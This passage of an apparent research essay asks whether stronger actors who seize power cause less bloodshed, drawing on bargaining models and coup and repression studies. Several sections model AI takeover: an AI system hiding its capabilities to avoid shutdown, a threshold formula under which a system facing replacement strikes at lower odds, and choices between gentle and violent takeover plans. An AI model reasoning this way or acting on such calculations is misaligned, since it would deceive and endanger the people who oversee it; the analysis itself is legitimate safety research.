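The range can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak side may bluff to get a better deal, and a strong side may hide its strength so that it can use it in a war. Fearon discusses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. He cites the historian Ian Nish, who writes that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, perhaps because the Japanese army had deliberately kept its strength secret.

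Fighting can also break out when both sides know the odds perfectly, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Suppose a declining power and a rising power divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both sums, and war costs each side $20. The declining power would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year.

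Fighting now is worth 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 to the declining power. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is $100. Next year the rising power could get 0.9 × $100 − $20 = $70 by fighting, so it won't leave the declining power more than $30. Peace is therefore worth at most $130, so the declining power attacks. The rising power would promise more than $30 next year to avoid this, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise.

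The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different kinds of war. These wars include preventive wars like the one in this example, surprise attacks by whichever side benefits from moving first, and fights over things that would make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

A third possible cause is that the prize can't be divided, as when two princes want one throne. Fearon finds this logically sound but less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. A president facing a coup might accept exile and a pension, though only if he trusts the plotters to pay it.

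Fearon's formula also shows when a side should surrender without a fight. If *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is 1 or more, B's expected winnings from war don't exceed its costs. In the $100 example, if A would win 85% of the time, fighting is worth $15 − $20 = −$5 to B, so B does better by handing over the full $100. A wide margin can thus produce a seizure in which nobody dies, but only if two conditions hold.

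A strong actor that keeps its capabilities secret may win more easily by surprise, but its opponents won't surrender unless they believe it has the advantage. An AI system might have a particular reason to hide its capabilities, since people who saw them might shut it down before it was ready.

B also has to expect to lose less by surrendering than by fighting. If it expects to lose the equivalent of $30 after giving up, for example because the winner will execute its leaders, then it prefers to fight and lose $5 on average. A decisively superior winner has less to fear from the people it spares, so its promise to spare them may be easier to believe. This supports the claim only if fear would be the winner's reason to kill.

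### Bargaining between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks the usual reasons for peace would often be missing.

People and AI systems would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. There has never been such a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of an AI system's chances in one. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, and thinks some decision-makers may put their own chance of victory at 100% because they can only imagine AI systems as docile.

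People and AI systems would also struggle to commit to a bargain, because AI systems keep improving. People would have reason to act while they could still win, and AI systems that expected this would have reason to attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, citing work by Fearon that suggests rational parties can often adjust their bargains to a gradual shift. Some of the obvious compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, an AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute.

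Goldstein's argument about how a war would escalate is the most relevant to collateral damage. Human armies sometimes spare civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs. In an illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is better for both, but on these numbers a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Mutual restraint is easier if both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians.

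AI systems trying to seize power may have no civilians to protect and no cities of their own. Biological weapons might not affect them, so they would gain nothing from a mutual ban. Their data centres may be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. The side resisting the takeover might therefore cause much of the collateral damage in such a war.

This argument partly contradicts the claim. If armies spare civilians because the enemy could retaliate in kind, their restraint depends on a rough balance of power. An actor too strong to fear retaliation would fight a shorter war but have one less reason to spare civilians.

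Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans. He compares such systems to people stepping on anthills, and says that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power approaches its limit, though they fall only for the stronger side. In Fearon's terms, *p* is close to 1 and *c*<sub>A</sub> is close to 0, so the stronger side saves almost nothing by accepting a surrender. Tiny preferences could then decide the outcome, as Christiano said of guarding people. In the bargaining model, a barely capable system therefore has several reasons to fight, but the model is of little use for predicting whether a decisively superior one would spare people.

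Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic about the starting point in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article. They argue that under current law humans and AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Each would try to disempower or destroy the other permanently. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and both would have something to lose by ending them.

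### When it pays to strike

An actor deciding whether to seize power has to compare an attempt with carrying on as it is. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *L* the loss if it tries and fails, and *W* the value of waiting. If it wins with probability *p*, an attempt is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. It should strike if this is at least *W*. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which striking makes sense:

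*p*\* = (*W* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system values winning at 100 and would lose 20 by failing. If carrying on is worth 40, its threshold is 60/120, or 0.5. If its developer then plans to replace it with a newer model that has different goals, so that carrying on is worth only 4, the threshold falls to 24/120, or 0.2. The system is no more capable than before, but it will now attempt a takeover that it expects to fail four times in five.

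If being caught is no worse for the system than being replaced would have been, even that threshold may be too high. With *L* at 0 and *W* at 4, the system would strike at a 4% chance of success. Punishing failure more harshly raises the threshold, and if *L* rises from 20 to 100, the threshold for the system facing replacement goes from 20% to 52%. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would raise *W*, and if *W* reached *V*, the system would have no reason to strike even if it were certain to succeed.

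An actor whose strength is growing also has to compare striking now with striking later. Suppose the same AI system has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 95% chance in a year. Striking now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, and striking in a year would be worth 94. But its developers may replace it or discover its plans before then, which would leave it with a payoff of 0. Waiting has the higher expected value only if the system's chance of lasting the year is above 52/94, or about 55%.

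Short time horizons thus produce weaker attackers. If the claim is right about harm given success, the threat of replacement makes takeover attempts less likely to succeed but makes successful ones more harmful.

How quickly an actor's chance of success grows also affects how wide its margin is when it strikes. An actor whose chance rises a little each month will tend to strike soon after it passes the threshold, before its margin is very wide. But if its chance jumps from 10% to 95% in one step, it may never be barely capable. Soares expects something close to this from AI systems.

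### Carlsmith's account of an AI system's incentives

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller list of factors in this decision. Four of his five factors match the terms in the formula: the AI system's chance of success, how much it values the outcome of a takeover, how much it dislikes the outcome of a failed one, and how satisfied it is with its best alternative. The fifth is inhibition, meaning how much the system dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

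If inhibition takes 30 off the value of winning in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.5 (60/120) to about 0.67 (60/90). Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has to consider how much she likes her job, how she feels about theft, whether she would enjoy the money while on the run, and what happens if she gets caught.

A decisively superior AI system can ignore much of this. It hardly needs to consider failure, and it has so many ways to take over that it can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions. Its decision then depends almost entirely on whether it would prefer to have taken over, and Carlsmith thinks a very weak preference might be enough. He argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on this assumption of easy takeover, and that the incentives are much less clear without it.

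This matters for collateral damage because a system with many routes to power can avoid the bloody ones if it wants to, while a system with only one has to take it or give up. Carlsmith also points out that the value of a takeover depends on what is left afterwards. Someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first.

We can add this to the formula by letting each actor choose between a gentle plan and a violent one. In the illustrative figures below, violence improves the chance of success but reduces the value of winning from 100 to 80 for an actor who cares about the damage. Failure still means a loss of 20.

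| Actor | Gentle plan | Violent plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely capable, cares about damage | 70% chance, worth 64 | 95% chance, worth 75 | Violent |
| Decisively superior, cares about damage | 97% chance, worth 96.4 | 99.9% chance, worth 79.9 | Gentle |
| Decisively superior, doesn't care | 97% chance, worth 96.4 | 99.9% chance, worth 99.9 | Violent |

The first two rows illustrate the claim. An actor that cares about damage switches to the gentle plan once that plan's chance of success passes about 79%, assuming the value of the violent plan stays at 75. In the third row the margin is the same as in the second, but the actor still kills, because violence raises its chance of success by three percentage points and has no downside for it.

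Inhibition also affects which weak systems attack at all, which can produce the same selection effect as with Sotala's caring and indifferent systems. If the only available plan would kill many people, a system that strongly dislikes killing won't attack, but one that doesn't mind killing will.

### What the choice to strike does to the evidence

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. In the model, the share of coups that succeed reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, and is a poor measure of how strong the governments were. Capozza uses this to explain why the success rate has stayed near one half even as coup attempts have become much rarer.

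If waiting is worth nothing, the threshold formula gives a *p*\* of 0.5 when *L* equals *V*, so a rate of one half would roughly imply that the plotters fear failure as much as they want to win.

Capozza also says that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. This makes more sense if such actors wait for better odds, because they have more to lose or a comfortable position to fall back on, than if coups are decided like battles. In Capozza's model, an actor's weight comes from its weapons, its place in the chain of command and how close it is to the centre of power. Having more people does not add weight, even for a large mob.

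This complicates the use of rank as a measure of capability. Suppose generals and captains have the same *V* and *L*, but a general's current life is worth 40 and a captain's is worth 4. On the earlier figures, a general waits for a 50% chance of success and a captain strikes at 20%. The general's coup does begin with better odds, but a difference in bloodshed could come from the captains' desperation rather than their narrower margin, even though both ranks want the same thing.

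Selection also narrows the range of observable margins. Plotters with no hope of success do not make an attempt, and those whose strength grows slowly strike before they become overwhelmingly strong. A dataset of coups may therefore contain few attempts at either extreme, which would make a real effect of margin hard to detect.

*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis on coups, tries to deal with this by jointly estimating two equations, one for whether a coup takes place and one for whether it succeeds. It finds that the expected chance of success has a significant effect on whether anyone attempts a coup. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) goes further by separating whether an overthrow is feasible from whether people want it. It uses a global game, a coordination game in which each person has a slightly different, imperfect view of the regime's strength.

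Researchers can make this separation only if they find a variable that affects one side of the decision and not the other. For example, a new barracks next to the palace might make a coup easier without making anyone more eager for one. Without such a variable, a desperate attempt by weak plotters and a confident attempt by strong ones can look the same in the data.

In Capozza's model, winners purge losers, so officers who haven't chosen a side rush to join whoever looks likely to win. A reputation for savagery can help plotters by making people afraid to be on the wrong side. But purges also harm whoever carries them out, and past a certain point a junta is so frightening that nobody wants to join it. At the extreme, terror leaves the state worthless and the risk of a coup disappears.

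So a savage group might win quickly, with little fighting, because so many officers defect to it. The killing would come afterwards, during consolidation.

Capozza concludes that when governments use terror against plotters, selective terror protects the regime and indiscriminate terror topples it. The threshold formula may explain this, because selective terror raises *L* for anyone who plots, while indiscriminate terror also lowers *W* for loyal officers, who might be killed whatever they do. An officer with nothing to gain by waiting will accept much worse odds of success.

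### Harm per attempt

All of this matters for how we compare weak and strong actors, because weak ones fail more often. Take another illustrative example, with harm in arbitrary units. A weak actor succeeds 30% of the time, doing 40 units of harm if it wins and 10 if it fails. A strong actor succeeds 95% of the time, doing 25 units if it wins and 10 if it fails. Their average harm per attempt is

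0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 10 = 19 for the weak actor, and

0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 10 = 24.25 for the strong one.

As with the crowbar and the drill, the answer depends on which measure we use. The claim holds if we count only successful attempts, since 40 is more than 25, but fails if we count all attempts, since 19 is less than 24.25.

The ranking per attempt would change if each of the weak actor's failures did more than 17.5 units of harm, or if each of its victories did more than 57.5. Lanchester's model shows how failures could do that much harm, since an actor that almost wins can do nearly as much damage as one that barely wins. An attack by 300 soldiers on 1,000 ends quickly with few losses, but an attack by 900 causes more losses than a successful attack by 3,000.

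These figures cover only the seizure and consolidation. If the winner does another 100 units of harm once it is secure, the averages become 49 and 119.25, because the strong actor reaches that stage about three times as often. A weak actor would have to do far more harm after winning to make up the difference.

Counting one attempt by each actor may also overstate the strong actor's relative harm. Weak actors with little to lose strike at low odds, so they may make more attempts. If each failure leads to another attempt with the same odds until one succeeds, a series of weak attempts does an average of 19/0.30, or about 63, units of harm, compared with 24.25/0.95, or about 26, for strong actors. Weak actors then do much more harm, at least until power is secure, unless people treat an early failure as a warning and prevent the next attempt.

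## Studies of bloodshed during coups

Slightly more than half of all coup attempts kill nobody. The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, studied why the rest turn violent, using new data on the deaths associated with 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Earlier researchers had explained why plotters want to avoid bloodshed, but not when it happens anyway. De Bruin found that:

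- coups led by senior officers were less bloody than coups led by junior officers and enlisted men;
- coups against military rulers were less bloody than coups against civilian dictators;
- coups against rulers who had set up rival forces to balance the army were no bloodier than coups against rulers who had not.

The result on rank supports the claim, because senior officers usually have more capability. The other two are harder to explain by margin alone.

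All three results are about deaths in general, not deaths of bystanders. In February 1936, before the period De Bruin studied, a group of Japanese officers, mostly lieutenants and captains, led more than a thousand soldiers in an uprising in central Tokyo. According to Orbach, they began by assassinating political and military leaders, but then became almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. They didn't fight to the end, even though they probably faced the firing squad. A count of everyone killed in the coup would include the assassinated leaders, but they were deliberate targets, not collateral damage. Junior officers may have to kill commanders whom a fellow general could win over. If so, their coups would kill more people than generals' coups even if bystanders were just as safe.

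### Success and bloodshed by rank

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for ten days. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. Combat officers, who have a job in the army but no share in political power, succeeded in 29%. The table shows the number of coups these percentages imply.

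| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 45 |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 203 |
| All | 477 | 229 | 248 |

Combat officers led 82% of the failures. This complicates De Bruin's result, because she compares attempts, while the claim is about attempts that succeed.

Suppose a successful coup kills 10 people and a failed one kills 50, whoever leads it. Coups by elite officers, 76.4% of which succeed, would then kill about 19 people on average (0.764 × 10 + 0.236 × 50). Coups by combat officers, 29% of which succeed, would kill about 38 (0.29 × 10 + 0.71 × 50). The average for combat officers would be about twice as high only because their coups fail more often.

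If successful coups by elite officers kill 50 people and failed ones kill 10, perhaps because many collapse before anyone shoots, the average for elite officers is about 41. For combat officers to have a higher average, each of their successful coups would have to kill more than 115 people. In that case, the difference in bloodshed between ranks would be strong evidence for the claim.

The first example may be closer to the truth, because armed resistance both kills people and makes a coup more likely to fail. A researcher could check this by comparing only successful coups. There should be enough of them, since Albrecht and colleagues count 207 among the 409 coups in De Bruin's data.

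Lists of coups also leave out cases at both ends of the capability range. Most weak plotters who give up before they start would have failed anyway, so omitting them has little effect on estimates of the harm successful coups cause.

The missing cases involving strong actors matter more. For example, a general may get a president to resign with a private warning. Leaving out these bloodless victories makes strong actors look more violent than they are, so the true effect of capability could be larger than it appears in the data.

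### Singh's explanation for the success of generals

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) uses a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Singh divides them into three levels by their leaders' rank. Generals usually lead coups from the top, majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels lead coups from the middle, and enlisted men and junior officers up to the rank of captain lead coups from the bottom. He found that coups were more likely to succeed the higher their leaders ranked. Orbach adds that, on Singh's account, coups from the lower levels are more likely to deteriorate into bloodshed and civil war.

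Singh explains this by treating coups as coordination games, in which officers try to end up on the same side as everyone else. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that he uses a standard game, the battle of the sexes. In this game, two people want different things, but each would rather go along with the other than act alone.

For example, suppose two commanders must each back either the president or the plotters. If they back the same side, nobody fights, and the commander who prefers that side gets 3 while the other gets 2. If they back opposite sides, their troops fight and both get 0. Each commander believes the other will join the plotters with probability *q*.

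The commander who prefers the president gets 2*q* on average by joining the coup and 3(1 − *q*) by staying loyal, so he joins if *q* is above 0.6. The commander who prefers the plotters gets 3*q* by joining and 2(1 − *q*) by staying loyal, so he joins if *q* is above 0.4. If both put *q* at 0.7, both join and the coup succeeds without fighting, and if both put it at 0.3, both stay loyal and it fails without fighting. If both put it at 0.5, only the commander who prefers the plotters joins, and their troops fight each other.

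Bloodshed in this example peaks when the outcome is most uncertain, much as it peaks near parity in Lanchester's model, but here the balance is between expectations rather than forces. A general with few troops might win without bloodshed because everyone assumes that the army supports him. A battle might start when a captain arrives with a column of tanks, because nobody knows whether to take him seriously.

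Plotters therefore try to convince other officers that the outcome is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". Generals can do this more easily because they have the connections and authority to control what other officers hear. In his interviews in Ghana, Singh also found that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, so they have little reason to resist a coup they think has already succeeded.

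Rabinowitz is not fully convinced by the Ghanaian evidence. Singh says the plotters of a failed 1967 coup there nearly won because they controlled the flow of information and discouraged high-level officers from opposing them. But the coup fell apart when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, which Rabinowitz takes as a sign that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

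Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that the theory assumes both sides care more about avoiding a fight within the army than about getting their way. In the example above, a commander who gets 2.5 instead of 0 from fighting for the president will never join the plotters, even if he is sure the other commander will. Making the outcome look settled therefore doesn't prevent bloodshed if some people would rather fight than accept it.

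### What rank measures

Sutton also objects that Singh's statistical case relies on only two factors, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may succeed more often simply because they command more force.

One reply is that the middle ranks command the fighting units, so if firepower decided coups, we might expect colonels to do better than generals. This reply fits Capozza's view that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. But generals can give colonels orders, so it is hard to separate a general's authority from the force under his command.

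The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin, in her 2020 book, found only a weak correlation between military strength and coup success. This doesn't answer Sutton either, because a country's army can be strong even if the plotters control very little of it.

It may not matter who is right when judging whether capability predicts collateral damage, since capability includes both force and the ability to shape expectations. It matters more for predictions about other kinds of actors. If generals' coups are less bloody because people expect generals to win, giving a junior officer more weapons won't necessarily make his coup less bloody.

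A more serious problem is that rank may reflect something other than capability. Albrecht and colleagues argue that elite officers usually want to rearrange the ruling coalition, while combat officers threaten the whole coalition. More of the people in power therefore stand to lose everything in a coup by combat officers, so they may resist harder. In the contest model, defenders who expect to die if they lose can make a fight very destructive even when the attacker is much more effective. Coups by combat officers could therefore be bloodier than coups by elite officers even if the margin were the same.

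Rank is also an imperfect guide to who belongs to the elite. Colonel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952 as an outsider, although General Naguib took part. By the time Nasser moved against Naguib in 1954, Nasser belonged to the ruling junta. Albrecht and colleagues classify the 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup and the 1954 coup as an elite-officer coup. De Bruin classifies coups by rank alone. Of the 381 coups in both datasets, 49 included a general but are classified as combat-officer coups by Albrecht and colleagues, and 40 had no general but are classified as elite-officer coups.

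They therefore differ on nearly a quarter of the coups they share, if the presence of a general is the test of high rank. The calculations above are only approximate, because the large difference in success rates comes from one way of classifying the leaders and the difference in bloodshed comes from another. Albrecht and colleagues planned to add the level of violence to their data, which would allow a test of whether coups by insiders are less bloody than coups by outsiders of the same rank.

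Even an army's commander may have only a small advantage over his opponents. The Journal of Democracy describes how Bolivia's army commander, Juan José Zúñiga, tried to storm the presidential palace in 2024, the day after President Arce dismissed him. The attempt failed because other senior officers didn't support him. His dismissal had left him with much less to lose. A dataset that classifies actors by rank would count him as strong, even though he had just lost the command that gave him his strength.

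### Why military rulers give up sooner

De Bruin gives three reasons why coups against military rulers are less bloody than coups against civilian dictators. Military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed. They are also more sensitive to the downsides of suppressing one by force. Because they tend to fare better after losing power, they also have less reason to try to keep it.

A small extension of the bargaining model shows how these reasons differ from margin. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler and fighting costs him 20. If he loses power, he also suffers a punishment worth *s*, whether he fought or surrendered. If the coup would win a fight with probability *p*, fighting is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *ps* − 20 to him, and surrendering is worth −*s*. He does better to surrender if

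*p* ≥ 1 − 20/(100 + *s*).

A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement (*s* = 0) surrenders once the plotters have an 80% chance of winning. One who expects a long prison sentence (*s* = 100) holds out until the plotters' chance reaches 90%, and one who expects execution (*s* = 300) holds out until it reaches 95%. If the plotters have an 85% chance, the first ruler surrenders and the other two fight.

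De Bruin's other reasons have similar effects. If a military ruler's loss from fighting is 30 instead of 20, and he expects no punishment, his threshold falls from 80% to 70%. If a civilian dictator with a threshold of 80% thinks the plotters have a 75% chance of succeeding when they really have an 85% chance, he fights by mistake.

The result for military rulers doesn't contradict the claim, because in this model every ruler still surrenders if he can see that the plotter has a large enough advantage in strength. But a plotter may also be able to avoid bloodshed without becoming stronger, by making his strength more visible or by offering a safe exile. De Bruin's comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better information and how much from a better life after losing power.

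### Rival forces and capture of the leader

Rulers often protect themselves with presidential guards, militarised police or other armed groups outside the army's chain of command, a practice researchers call counterbalancing. If bloodshed depends on how far the plotters' strength exceeds the resistance they face, counterbalancing should make coups bloodier, because it adds to that resistance.

Counterbalancing does seem to reduce the plotters' chance of winning. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) explains that for her 2020 book she compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. She also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, of which 12 failed. The main reason for the failures was that members of the rival forces resisted. They had a motive to resist because a new regime might disband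 them. Difficulty in coordinating the plot mattered less.

Her finding of no extra bloodshed in the 2019 study is therefore surprising. It may be that determined resistance ends some coups quickly. In Lanchester's model, 300 attackers against 1,000 defenders lose fast and with few casualties. A rival force could reduce bloodshed in some cases, by making an evenly matched coup hopeless, and increase it in others. The average might then hardly change, even if the margin between the sides mattered in every case.

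De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt was higher in the year after a ruler set up a new rival force, partly, she argues, because the new force breeds resentment in the army. She acknowledges that the cause could run the other way, since rulers may create these forces because they already expect a coup. Either way, there is little sign that rival forces deter plotters. If plotters did wait for better odds when facing a rival force, only the stronger attempts would appear in the data.

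The most important explanation for collateral damage may be that a few very large conflicts cause the extra harm. In her book, De Bruin found that coups rarely lead to civil war, but are more likely to when the ruler has an armed rival force. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one there in 1965 that became a civil war.

To see how this could fit with the 2019 result, suppose a coup kills 5,000 people if it becomes a civil war and 10 if it doesn't. If 1% of coups become civil wars when there is no rival force and 3% do when there is one, the average death tolls are about 60 and 160. A researcher who counted only deaths during the coup would see no difference. Even one who counted every death might struggle to detect the difference, because it depends on so few cases. Bystanders are likely to suffer most in those rare wars, so the lack of extra bloodshed in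 a typical coup doesn't show that a narrow margin is harmless.

Presidential guards, one type of rival force, may matter for a different reason. Matthews, in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, uses data on leaders' fates during coups from 1950 to 2017. He finds that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has a presidential guard, and that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters capture the leader.

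Capturing one person can take much less force than defeating an army, and it can change what everyone else expects. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 thought his death was essential because they believed their soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. According to Orbach, their support crumbled once it became clear he had survived, although they kept telling other officers that the whole army was with them.

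Matthews's results suggest that some kinds of capability reduce bloodshed more than others. An actor who can reach the leader may not need to fight anyone else, while an actor with more troops but no way into the palace may have to fight across the capital. However, the results are about whether coups succeed, and capturing the leader may be partly a result of winning, since plotters who have already defeated the palace guard will find it easier to seize the president.

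### Bloodshed in recent African coups

The Institute for Security Studies' *The evolution of coups in Africa* associates the first wave of African coups, in the 1960s and 1970s, with senior officers. It describes those coups as generally bloody and says that twelve African leaders died in them. African coups therefore don't fit a simple pattern in which higher-ranking officers cause less bloodshed.

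More recent coup plotters in Africa have tended to rank lower. In 2022, De Bruin and Maggie Dwyer wrote in Good Authority that only three of the eleven coup attempts there since 2019 had involved a general, compared with 45% of attempts between 1990 and 2015. They repeated the finding that coups from the lower ranks tend to be more violent, and cited an attempt in Guinea-Bissau that year in which 11 people died.

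International IDEA's *The new model of coups d'état in Africa* covers nearly the same period and counts nine attempted or successful coups since 2020. It emphasises how little violence there was, with far fewer deaths than in earlier coups such as those in Ghana in 1966 and Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Outside Sudan, the leaders were between 34 and 41 years old and included two colonels, a lieutenant colonel and a captain.

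Both accounts could be right, since coups by junior officers may be bloodier than coups by generals at any given time, while all coups have become less bloody over the decades. Nine cases are also too few to overturn a result based on 377, and a single attempt can change the pattern in such a small sample, as the hours of fighting in Niger's capital in August 2026 showed.

International IDEA suggests that public support may explain some of the restraint. It cites a survey in which 82% of people in Mali said they felt relieved by the 2020 coup, and says that crowds in Burkina Faso welcomed the January 2022 coup. Soldiers may be less willing to die for a president whom most people want gone, and may expect their colleagues to feel the same way.

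If so, rank is a particularly poor measure of margin in these coups, because it describes only the attackers. A colonel facing a president whom almost nobody will defend can have a wider margin than a general facing a president with a loyal guard. Albrecht and colleagues find that combat officers led two-thirds of coup attempts between 2000 and 2017, so researchers who treat all combat officers as weak may misjudge many of the more recent attempts.

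## Studies of repression after successful and failed coups

In December 2008, Captain Dadis Camara seized power in Guinea a day after the death of Lansana Conté, its longtime dictator. He didn't have to defeat an established ruler, and some people welcomed him at first. Nine months later, his security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against the government, and a count of deaths during the coup would exclude them.

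If the claim holds for consolidation, actors who win power by a narrow margin should kill more people afterwards than those who win by a wide one. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers have instead compared repression before and after coups, after successful and failed coups, and after coups against different kinds of government.

### Repression before and after coups

Four political scientists studied coups against dictatorships since 1950. They compared repression in the calendar year after each attempt with repression in the year before, using a human rights index that corrects for monitors becoming stricter over time. Comparing each country with itself matters because coups may be more common in countries that are already repressive.

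Repression rose after coups that set up a new dictatorship and fell after coups that led to democracy. Both changes have been larger since the end of the Cold War. Repression also fell after failed coups and after coups that only replaced the leader within the same regime, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

Albrecht and colleagues argue that elite officers usually want only to rearrange the ruling coalition. If so, the officers most likely to succeed would tend to lead the coups that don't increase repression, which could be weak support for the claim that more capable actors cause less collateral damage. But a winner who keeps the old regime also has fewer enemies to remove, however large his advantage, and that could explain why repression doesn't increase.

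The yearly comparison skips the year of the coup, so it can miss a purge in the first few weeks. The same researchers therefore counted civilians killed by the state or its supporters in the 12 months before and after 49 coup attempts between 1990 and 2014. Killings fell after only one of the 49, a failed attempt. Killings rose substantially after some of the seven coups that set up new dictatorships and some of the 30 that failed. They also rose after the five coups that changed only the leader, though one extreme case accounts for most of that increase.

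Killings fell after only one of the 49 coups, but a country with no recorded killings in the year before a coup could only stay the same or get worse. The seven coups that led to democracy had no recorded killings before or after. The median change was zero for every group except the coups that only changed the leader, and the increase in that group was not statistically significant.

The typical coup seems to have little effect on state killing, but a few lead to many deaths. Killing on the scale of Indonesia in 1965 would dominate any average that included it.

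### Successful coups compared with failed ones

Countries that have coups differ in many ways from countries that don't, so some researchers compare successful attempts with failed ones. Meyersson does this in research on economic development, reasoning that all of these countries faced a similar risk of a coup, but doesn't treat the comparison as a true experiment because chance alone doesn't decide which coups happen.

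Repression appears to increase after both successful and failed coups. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, cite work by Jean Lachapelle that links successful coups to more repression. Curtice and Arnon, in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, used data from 1980 to 2015 and found that respect for physical integrity rights (protections from political killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment) declined after both kinds of coup. They argue that governments repress people after a coup to look strong and to settle scores.

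Curtice and Arnon also found that the cycle of retaliation lasts longer after failed coups, which they attribute to the difficulty of identifying targets. This doesn't fit easily with the yearly comparison above, in which repression hardly changed after failures. That comparison covered only dictatorships and looked one year ahead, so it could have missed slow retaliation and any crackdown in democracies.

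If repression rises after both successful and failed coups, comparing the two greatly understates the harm of an attempt. Suppose state killings rise by 80 after a successful coup and by 50 after a failed one. The difference of 30 measures how much it matters who wins, but the successful coup still led to 80 more deaths than if nobody had tried.

### The supporters of the fallen government

In *Differences Matter*, Bjørnskov and Pfaff (2021) studied coups between 1960 and 2010. When a non-democratic regime replaced a democracy, respect for physical integrity rights fell, although the effect faded over time. Civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military ones in the year after taking power.

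A civilian who seizes power has less direct control over the army than a general does, so this might be a case of weaker winners using more violence. Bjørnskov and Pfaff instead attribute it to differences in how easily regimes can repress people and buy their support. If so, a general and a civilian with the same margin could still behave differently.

Coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 provide a better test, because the resistance that winners could expect varied somewhat. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov found that repression increased more when the coup overthrew a left-wing government. They argue that unions and similar organisations often support such governments and could bring large numbers of people onto the streets.

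This finding probably supports the claim more directly than any other on coups and repression. If two juntas have equal force, the one facing a well-organised opposition has a smaller margin over its opponents, and on this evidence it represses more. However, the officers who overthrew left-wing governments may also have hated the left enough to persecute its supporters even if those supporters had posed no threat.

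Dahl and Gleditsch find in global data that popular mobilisation makes democratic change more likely, and that its effect almost doubles when there is also a coup. Without mobilisation, successful coups tend to make a country more autocratic. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship did not set out to create a democracy, but huge crowds came out to celebrate, and later demonstrations strengthened the moderates within the army.

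These results are compatible if it matters whose side the crowds are on. Portugal's new rulers could gain supporters by offering elections, whereas a junta that has just overthrown a popular left-wing president would probably lose any it held. Timing may matter too. A junta can arrest union leaders before they call a strike, but once a million people are in the street, ordering soldiers to shoot may turn them against the junta.

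Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, studied repression in 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. According to Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II*, they found that autocrats harshly repress protest to keep the support of military leaders. But repression that is heavier than people expect can draw out more protesters, who see it as a sign that the regime is desperate. Insecure rulers therefore have reasons to use more violence and reasons to use less, and some offer concessions instead.

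### How long new rulers remain at risk

Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than 70% of people who take power in a coup still hold it the following year, fewer than 50% after two years, and fewer than 25% after six.

If we treat those limits as exact, about 30% of new rulers lose power in the first year, and about 29% of those left lose it in the second. The rate then falls to about 16% a year over the next four years. This suggests that new rulers often need at least two years to consolidate power.

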